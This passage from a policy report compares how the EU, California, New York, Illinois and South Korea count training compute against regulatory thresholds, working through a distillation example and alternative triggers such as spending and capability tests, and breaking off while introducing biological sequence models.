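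The European Commission's 30 percent tolerance is much larger than the 5 percent by which the model exceeds the threshold. If the company reports 10.5, the true figure could be from 7.35 to 13.65. If the true figure is 10.5, any reported figure from 8.1 to 15 would be within the tolerance. Two companies with identical projects could therefore make honest estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. A company whose best estimate is 10.5 still has to notify, and can't subtract 30 percent first. It also has to document its assumptions and the estimate's uncertainty.

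The exemption for public data would give this company an easy way to get below the threshold. If it published its synthetic dataset, the 1.5 would apparently no longer count towards C, leaving 9. The Commission's reason for the exemption doesn't apply here, because the company knows exactly which text its teacher model generated, but the wording doesn't limit the exemption to other people's data. The Commission might object that the compute still contributed to the new model's capabilities. Publication would also give the data to competitors, which may deter a company more than a legal objection.

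### Is a distilled model a new model?

Counting C requires knowing where one model ends and the next begins. Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider later develops from that run belongs to the same model. Several products built on one pre-training run would therefore presumably be a single model, and the provider would count their shared pre-training only once.

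Distillation is harder to classify, and paragraph 23 lists it among the techniques that make it difficult to delineate a model. In the project above, the company trained both teacher and student. If the student counts as further development of the teacher, the two are a single model, which the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP already puts over the threshold. The student then carries systemic risk whatever its own compute. If the student is a new model, paragraph 122 allows the company to leave out the teacher's training, and C is 10.5.

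Paragraph 122 also applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that a provider that trains a model on the model's own outputs doesn't have to count its pre-training a second time. Taken literally, the phrase would let the provider leave out the pre-training altogether, but that can't be the intention, because the annex elsewhere requires providers to count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

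Whether the teacher's training counts may depend on how the student starts. If the student's parameters are random at first and it then learns from trillions of tokens, it has a large pre-training run of its own, and its lifecycle can reasonably begin there. DistilBERT instead started with every second layer of its teacher, BERT. Under the annex, the provider of a student like that should count the training behind the inherited weights, but the training of parent models is exempt, and BERT was both the source of the weights and a parent model. If the company in the example had copied layers from its teacher, C would be 40.5 with the teacher's training and 10.5 without it. Including the teacher's training seems the better reading, since it directly produced some of the student's starting parameters, but the guidelines don't settle the conflict.

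The teacher might need its own notification. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the guidelines treat a model as being on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A teacher that wrote much of a commercial model's training data might meet that description. The company could argue that writing the data was part of development. None of the Commission's examples involves an unreleased teacher.

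Paragraph 23 doesn't apply when another company modifies the model. The European Commission generally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP is far below the limit. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed the limit.

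### When an EU provider has to notify

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they cross it, because they allocate chips to large runs in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate C before pre-training starts. In the example, the company would add 8, 1 and 1.5 and send its notification before training the model.

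If the company had expected to need only 0.8 for synthetic data, its first estimate would have been 9.8. It would not have had to notify yet, but it would have had to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If its engineers later rejected more of the teacher's answers than planned and had to generate replacements, C could pass 10 after most of the training was done. The two weeks would start when the company realised this.

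Providers have to keep monitoring compute after release. The recital refers to work done before deployment, but the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. A provider that releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would apparently have to notify the Commission, because the total exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

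In the notification, the provider has to give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how it calculated it. The provider can also argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark results. Safety measures don't count as evidence at this stage, because the Commission regards them as managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

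The Commission considers how far C exceeds the threshold when it judges whether a model is among the most advanced. The company in the example therefore has a better chance than one whose model used ten times as much compute. Its chances should also improve over time, because the Commission compares its model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and those keep getting better.

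The Commission can designate even a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If a provider fails to submit a required notification, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

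### California

California passed the first of three similar state laws, SB 53. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

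California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. These quotations come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation.

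This clause essentially counts F. It names pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or experiments. The resulting count for the example project is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of California's threshold.

The word "include" doesn't rule out counting other compute. A regulator could argue that the computing power a model was "trained using" covers the power used to generate its training data. A narrower reading is more natural, since the lawmakers listed several kinds of training and no other work. California has no equivalent of the Commission's annex to resolve such questions.

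Another difference is whether integer operations count. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, which make up most of training. But developers sometimes convert a finished model to integer arithmetic so that it generates text faster. If the company's teacher model generated all the synthetic data in integer arithmetic, a literal reading of Article 51 would exclude those operations and bring C down to 9. The Commission's instruction to count all operations equally suggests that it would disagree with this reading, though the instruction mentions only differences in floating-point precision.

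SB 53 also treats modified models differently than the EU does. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the count for the new model includes the compute from the original training run, so a small adjustment to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP produces another frontier model. But the company that fine-tuned it probably doesn't become a "frontier developer". That definition requires a person to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which most naturally means their own computing power and not the original developer's.

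A developer that starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 operations is covered before the run finishes. It must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue does not affect whether its model counts as a frontier model.

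None of these documents has to state the model's training compute. The transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include a FLOP figure or a method of estimation. Developers also don't have to notify the state when they cross the threshold. If a company wrongly concludes that its model used 9 × 10^25 operations, California may never see the calculation. In the EU, the same company would have had to notify the Commission at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

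The definition may change. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend to the legislature any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### New York and Illinois

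New York first passed a law with a different definition and then largely adopted California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its counting clause uses the same words as California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so the example project's total is again 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

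The earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), covered a model only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and the compute for its "final training run" cost more than $100 million at average American cloud prices. The definition mentions the final run only in the cost condition.

That version also covered distillation. A student of a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its own final run cost more than $5 million and its capabilities were similar to its teacher's. Developers did not have to add the teacher's compute to the student's. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the final run in the example would cost $6.3 million, but the student would still have fallen outside the law because its teacher used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to be a frontier model. With a teacher of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, costing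 about $105 million, the law could have applied to both.

The amendment removed the rule on distillation along with the cost tests. Under the current wording, a student's status depends on its own training, even if its teacher is a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment also changed the test for a large developer from spending on compute to revenue.

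New York's version requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to include training compute, but the New York State Senate text allows the office to require further information, so the office could ask for a FLOP estimate without a new law.

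Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The threshold is again 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the count as covering "the original training run and any material modifications to a preceding foundation model". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the definitions closely follow those of California and New York. The project's count would therefore be 9 × 10^24 here too.

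Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies as a first in American law. An auditor would be well placed to examine a developer's compute records. But the audits apply only to companies that the law already covers, so they would miss a company that undercounts the compute used for its only large model and concludes that it is not a frontier developer.

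### The federal rules that came first

All three states use a figure that first appeared in federal policy. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110. The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the states did not copy it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

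That same month, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion rule, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which unpublished model weights needed an export licence. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the new administration announced that it would rescind it. Neither measure would have covered the example project as a general language model, since even T is below 10^26 FLOP.

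### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. They impose extra safety duties on what lawyers writing in English call high-performance AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. Operators of systems that meet it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life.

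Compute is only part of South Korea's test. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* translates the draft decree's measure as "cumulative computation used for learning" and says a system must also meet criteria that the government publishes separately. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model has to satisfy every criterion, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. A model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore fall outside the duties if it was no longer near the technical frontier. In the EU, the same model would be presumed to be covered, and its provider would have to argue for an exception.

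The threshold is a total number of operations, as the other descriptions make clear. ZwillGen instead gives the unit as floating-point operations per second, which would make the threshold a measure of speed. A company would need about 100 billion H100 chips running at their peak 16-bit speed to reach 10^26 FLOP per second.

South Korea's law and the EU's Act both use the word "cumulative", but they may not count the same things. The Commission's exemptions for teachers and experiments come from its own guidelines, which have no force in South Korea. "Computation used for learning" could mean only the operations that train the model, or it could also include generating the synthetic data from which the model learns. The example project's count would be 9 under the first reading and 10.5 under the second. Even T would be only 60.7, well short of 100.

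Few models come near South Korea's threshold. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it applies to only a very limited set of advanced models. This may be why the exact meaning of "cumulative" has mattered less there than in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower.

### The same project under every rule

The thresholds of the EU, California and South Korea are in force by the end of 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. The table again uses units of 10^24 FLOP, and its entries for the American states are based on the assumption that only training compute counts.

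| Rule | In force | Threshold | Project's count | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | since 2 August 2025 | more than 10 | 10.5 | yes, unless rebutted |
| California | since 1 January 2026 | more than 100 | 9 | no |
| South Korea | since 22 January 2026 | at least 100, plus other criteria | 9 or 10.5 | no |
| New York | from 1 January 2027 | more than 100 | 9 | no |
| Illinois | from 1 January 2027 | more than 100 | 9 | no |

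Only C and T exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and none of the three totals reaches 10^26. The uncertainty about the American and South Korean wording therefore does not affect a project of this size. It would affect a project ten times as large, for which F would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, C would be 1.05 × 10^26 and T would be 6.07 × 10^26.

A company with that project would be far above the EU threshold by any count. In California, the law would not apply if the count covers only the training run and later modifications, but it would if "include" leaves room for synthetic data. The company would have to decide for itself whether it is covered, and it has no duty to show anyone its estimate. In South Korea, whether the law applies would depend on the meaning of "cumulative" and on the other criteria. So the company could owe safety duties in South Korea but not in California for the same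 model.

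## Should a threshold count all development compute, or something else?

The EU's cumulative count (C) lies between final-run compute (F) and total development compute (T). An industry body has proposed a narrower count, limited to the training that produced the model, while a group of researchers has proposed a broader one that covers most of the project behind it. Others would stop counting operations for each model and instead regulate companies by their spending, or models by tests of what they can do.

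### Count only the model's own training

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2024) proposes a narrow count. The Forum, a consortium of large AI companies, would leave out compute used for discarded versions and branches of a model because information from them is not explicitly included in the final model. It would also leave out calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

This count depends only on how the model was trained, so two companies that train identical models in the same way get the same figure, even if one found the design only after a hundred failed attempts. The count is also easy to produce. The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. A company that makes many post-trained variants of one foundation model would have to report only the best one in each six-month period.

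The Forum's count isn't always the lowest. If a developer joins several finished models and then trains them together, the Forum would count the compute used for all of them, while Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component's compute if the result is a mixture-of-experts model. But the Forum would count a chat model and a safety filter separately if they run side by side and were never trained together.

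The brief doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that it leaves the distillation loophole open.

### Count the project and itemise it

Casper and colleagues would count the computation a developer's chips actually perform, including multiplications by zero, which are common when engineers switch off random parts of a network during training. They would also count the compute used to prepare data and train teacher models. A developer would gain nothing by moving work from the final run to an earlier stage, because the total would stay the same.

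They would also require an itemised report that an auditor could check. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. A regulator could see, for example, that a model with a small final run had a teacher model that took a lot of compute to train. This information would be useful whichever total the law compares with its threshold.

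The paper's first version, from February 2025, counted all compute spent on developing a model, including evaluations and branches that did not lead to the final one. The version later accepted for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, counts only compute "upstream of the final AI system". It is unclear whether this includes a large abandoned run, whose lessons may have informed the released model even though none of its parameters went into it. The workshop version still criticises the Forum for excluding discarded branches, which suggests that at least some of them should count.

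Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for compute and money, because a developer can exchange one for the other. For example, generating training data by machine is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer could avoid using that compute by paying people to write the data, which is expensive. A project designed to stay under one threshold might then exceed the other.

### Regulate the company

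In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the amount only as an illustration, and say a law could use spending on compute instead.

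They argue that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret, which a foreign government could steal and use to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a capable autonomous agent and a weaker model that knows unpublished details about biological threats. The weaker model might fall far below any compute threshold.

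Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. With banks, they supervise the company, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its processes fail. A widely used AI service is more like a bank's products, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

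A company-level trigger also avoids some awkward counting questions. If a developer uses a regulated model to find a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold, should the new model be regulated too? If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, does all that computation count as training? Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers could answer such questions, but that each state might answer differently and the answers would soon be out of date.

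California and New York already use revenue, but only to add duties for developers that have met the compute test. A revenue threshold can also cover different companies than a threshold based on research spending. A well-funded laboratory with no product on sale might spend billions on research and earn almost nothing, so it would escape California's extra duties for large developers even if it had a frontier model.

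The main weakness of a trigger set at a high level of spending is that it misses capable models from smaller companies. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 would clearly have met the $1 billion trigger. MiniMax and Z.ai would have met it only if their other research costs were several times larger than their compute costs.

### Test what the models can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. A test could identify a dangerous model that took little compute to develop, and clear a harmless one that took a lot. The Frontier Model Forum says that thresholds based more directly on capabilities would be preferable, but that compute is a useful proxy until such methods mature.

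But someone has to decide which models to test. Transformer argues that testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that predictably pose no risk, and that only the largest companies could afford them. Like Heim and Koessler, it would use compute only to choose which models to test. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

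Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Much of what the public knows about these capabilities comes from the developers' own investigations. The objection is weaker if a compute or spending threshold makes testing compulsory, because a company can't avoid regulation by not testing. It could still choose easy tests, so the regulator would need some control over the testing.

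Tests also come too late for duties that apply during training, when a dangerous capability may first appear and is hardest to measure.

### Do experiments make a model more dangerous?

Suppose two companies release models with identical weights, but one found the right design on its first attempt and the other abandoned ten large runs first. The models have the same capabilities, so the ten failed runs don't affect how dangerous either one is to release. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend excluding discarded branches, because they think such experiments advance the field in general rather than one model's capabilities.

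This argument works once the model exists, but a threshold has to predict its capabilities beforehand. A developer who has tested many designs will probably get more out of each operation in the final run, and F doesn't reflect this. T might therefore improve the prediction. Published scaling laws can't show whether it does, because they cover only single training runs.

T may not help much. Barnett found that other organisations developed most of the techniques he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, so the experiments behind them don't appear in DeepSeek's total. T measures how much compute a developer used for research, which can be very different from how much knowledge went into its model.

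The knowledge gained from experiments still matters for regulation, but it belongs mainly to the company. Its researchers can use it in their next model, and a thief could use it elsewhere. This is a stronger reason for company-level duties, such as protecting research secrets, than for adding the experiments' compute to one model's total.

### How should developers divide shared research?

Any threshold on total development compute (T) needs a rule for counting research that benefits several models. Suppose a company spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on shared experiments and then trains three models, and the law limits each model's T to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows three possible rules, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is 30.

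| Model | F | T with all research added to each model | T with research divided equally | T with research divided in proportion to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8 | 48 | 21.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 4 | 44 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Small | 2 | 42 | 15.3 | 7.7 |

Counting all of the research compute toward each model puts all three over the limit. Dividing it equally puts none over, and dividing it in proportion to F puts only the large one over. Each rule is defensible. The first reflects that every model benefits from all of the research, but it counts the same operations three times. The other two count each operation once, but a company could lower the large model's share by releasing another model.

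Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable here and rely on itemised reports to expose questionable choices. They also suggest that regulators might treat a developer or a family of related models as one unit, partly to avoid repeating the same requirements for nearly identical models. A regulator that did this would not need to divide the research among models, which is a strong argument for asking about research at the company level.

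If the company trains a fourth model next year using the same research, it would have to either recalculate the first three totals or count none of that research toward the fourth. Recalculating could drop an already released model below the threshold, and so out of regulation, even though the model had not changed.

### What can an outsider check?

Regulators cannot look up F or T directly. To check F, Erben and colleagues recommend comparing a developer's reported architecture-based and hardware-based compute estimates, and investigating if they differ widely. They also recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who reveal that reported figures are false.

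The performance check is imprecise. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose true figures are known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The check could therefore reveal a tenfold error in a developer's report, but not a 50 percent error. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a language model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who trusted that estimate would have suspected an honest developer of hiding a model above the EU threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they compute before answering.

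Cloud companies could provide better evidence, since they have data on the workloads that run on their chips. Erben and colleagues note that these companies may resist sharing the data, and that the EU's legal authority to demand it is unclear. Developers might also split their work between providers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes how a developer could divide a run among three or four data centres so that none of them performs enough computation to trigger an identity check. The article acknowledges that such a run is difficult to coordinate. According to Transformer, a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model would be unlikely to also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

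An outsider can estimate a company's total computing capacity more easily than the compute behind one of its models. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of their sizes and owners. But total capacity puts only a loose upper limit on any one model's T, so a regulator would still depend on internal records. An auditor with those records could check T, but would have to judge what thousands of jobs were for.

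Spending is easier to check where companies publish audited accounts, as MiniMax and Z.ai did. But if a spending trigger covers only research on broadly capable AI, someone has to separate spending on that research from spending on other work. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool for all workloads, so separating its spending would involve a lot of judgement.

Erben and colleagues also propose reducing paperwork by letting a provider certify that all the techniques it had not itemised together took less than 20 percent of training compute. Regulators could ask for details if they were concerned about a particular technique. This would help with F or C, where a few large stages use most of the compute, but rarely with T, because experiments alone often take more compute than the final run.

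### Safety work and creative accounting

A count that includes safety work can discourage it. Suppose the limit on T is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a project has reached 4.9 × 10^25. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to test the model for dangerous capabilities, it crosses the limit, but it could stay below by testing less. A count based on F does little to discourage safety work, since evaluations don't count and fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests has usually taken a small share of the total.

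Casper and colleagues deal with the problem by exempting work done only to reduce risks to society. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for risks to national security. The developer would have to show in its report that the work did not also make the model more capable.

Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions for training techniques because safety training can also improve a model's capabilities, and the two purposes are often hard to separate. For example, training a model to follow its developer's rules may also teach it to follow complicated instructions. Their objection is weaker for evaluations, which don't change the model unless the developer trains on the results. The EU already excludes evaluations from C, and a threshold on T could do the same without much risk of abuse.

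Developers have some room to avoid every trigger. With F, a developer can move computation into teacher models or generated data. With T, it can describe experiments as general research, assign them to another project or label them as safety work. A company near a spending limit can classify research as product maintenance or move it to a separate firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention regulating closely related companies as a group, which would make it harder to avoid the limit by moving research to a separate firm.

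Developers probably have the most leeway in reporting T, because so much of it depends on what a piece of work was for. An auditor can ask how a developer produced the weights from a final run, but a failed experiment may leave only a log file and an engineer's recollection of its purpose. Itemised reports make false descriptions riskier, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports also add work and require companies to share sensitive information.

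### A pioneer and a follower

Counting all development compute instead of only the final training run can reverse which of two developers a law covers. For example, a pioneer might run many experiments and then train a fairly small model, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the final run and 8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A follower might read the published research, run a few tests and train a larger model, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the final run and 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

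| Rule | Pioneer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| F above 10^25 | not covered | covered |
| T above 5 × 10^25 | covered | not covered |
| T above 10^25 | covered | covered |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | not for this project alone | not for this project alone |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | depends on the results | depends on the results |

The spending rule covers neither developer because both projects fall well below its $1 billion limit. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the pioneer's compute would cost $56 million and the follower's $14 million. Even if salaries and low utilisation made the pioneer's project five times as expensive, it would cost about $280 million.

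Applying the 10^25 limit to T instead of F covers both developers, but it also lowers the effective threshold for F. The pioneer's T is ten times its F. If that ratio stayed the same, its models would cross the limit once F reached 10^24, which is 90 percent lower. The follower's T is only 1.7 times its F, so its models would cross once F reached 6 × 10^24, which is 40 percent lower.

Raising the limit can't fully undo this, because no single multiplier fits both companies. With the factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for older language models, the limit would become 2.2 × 10^25. The pioneer would be covered and the follower would fall just below the limit, even though the follower's final run was 50% larger than the pioneer's.

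Neither count shows which model is more dangerous. If the pioneer's experiments made its training 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's, its 8 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as the follower's 1.2 × 10^25. F would then treat two equally capable models differently. But if the follower used the pioneer's published methods, its larger run would probably produce the better model, and F would rank the two correctly. So F works best when research spreads quickly, and it is most misleading when a company keeps an important discovery secret.

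Developers who catch up later are a problem for both counts. Hyperdimensional notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. Suppose a third developer arrives a year after the pioneer and uses better methods to train an equally capable model with an F of 5 × 10^24 and a T of 6 × 10^24. That model falls below every compute limit in the table, and only a capability test could identify it. According to the article, a fixed threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper, while a rising threshold misses small models that have caught up.

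How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If regulators want to learn about a dangerous capability when it first appears, they need to examine only the leading models. If they want safeguards on every model with that capability, they also have to find the models that reach it later. Erben and colleagues prefer the first purpose. They would lower a compute threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also cover many old and harmless models. They would use other rules to deal with capabilities that have spread.

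A regulator interested in both the pioneer and the follower could use different triggers for different duties. It could use F or C to determine which models need testing, and research spending to determine which companies have to protect their discoveries and report on their experiments. The spending limit would have to be well below $1 billion to cover a company like the pioneer. Developers above either limit could itemise the rest of T for information only, so that no duty would depend on how they divided it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a related combination, in which one model above a threshold brings the whole company's risky activities under regulation.

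### How many models would the threshold cover?

Counting all development compute would put more models above a threshold, and the number above it is already growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts with 90 percent confidence that there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning expect the compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40 percent of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

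The early forecasts fit Epoch AI's count reasonably well. The median forecasts are 23 models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, and a straight line between them gives 34 in mid-2025. Epoch's list, which stops with models released around then, contains 33. Epoch could not rule out another 22, and including all of them would bring the total to 55, above the median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch calls only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision and ten of them speculative.

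Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their intervals. But they had used data from the same years to build the forecast, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their forecasts for later years will be harder tests. The first is a median of 77 models by the end of 2026, with an interval of 51 to 119.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. The projection ranges from about 10 in its conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies stay near the frontier.

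These forecasts do not cover exactly the models that the EU will regulate. Some models are available only in China, and it is unclear whether the EU will treat video generators as general-purpose models. Epoch's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run. Both forecasts also rely on a database of notable models, so they probably miss some less prominent ones.

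Both forecasts also use training-run compute, not T. Kumar and Manning's medians for 2028 imply 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If T were five times F for every model, a limit of 10^25 on T would equal a limit of 2 × 10^24 on F. Assuming that models between 10^24 and 10^25 are at least as common as those in that range and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, applying the limit to T would add about 60 models to the 165 in the median forecast. Most of these would be well behind the frontier.

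Erben and colleagues think 10^25 already covers too many models. They recommend a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change between 2025 and 2028.

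A moving threshold can jump suddenly, though. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after its release in February 2025. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list reach that threshold, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not. Erben and colleagues warn that a moving threshold would make planning harder for other developers, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it.

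## Why does the same FLOP count mean different things for protein and language models?

In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, a model of protein sequences, with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about half as much compute in 2020. GPT-3 could write articles, translate and answer questions on many subjects. xTrimoPGLM can't do any of these things, but it can propose new proteins. A regulator who knew only the two FLOP counts would think the models were similar.

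### Three kinds of biological model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, drawn from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid.

Structure predictors work out a protein's shape from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which takes in a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, and outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens. In a blind test on newly solved structures in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions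 with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs.

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Some predict the next amino acid, and others fill in hidden ones. Biologists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. Meta's ESM-2 uses only sequences. Its successor, ESM3, also uses structures and other information, so *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a hybrid.

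Genome models process DNA, which has four letters and contains both the instructions for proteins and the stretches that control when a gene is active. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on genomes from all known branches of life. Researchers can use such models to find functional stretches of DNA, judge whether a change is likely to be harmful, or write new sequences.

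### How much compute do they use?

Compute estimates are scarcer for biological models than for language models. Epoch AI had figures for only 163 of the 361 biological models in one version of its database. This is partly because biological models have many different designs, and 6PD works for only some of them.

The formula works well for xTrimoPGLM, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion amino acids. It gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the estimate in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At peak speed for the whole period, the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate implies about 18 percent utilisation, slightly below the usual range for language models.

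Applying 6PD to AlphaFold 2, with amino acids counted as the data, would miss most of the computation. The model stores information about every pair of amino acids in a protein, and updates each pair using the triangles it forms with every third amino acid. A protein with 400 amino acids has 160,000 ordered pairs and 64 million ordered triples, and the same parameters process all of them.

| Model | Learns from | Final-run compute (FLOP) | Basis |
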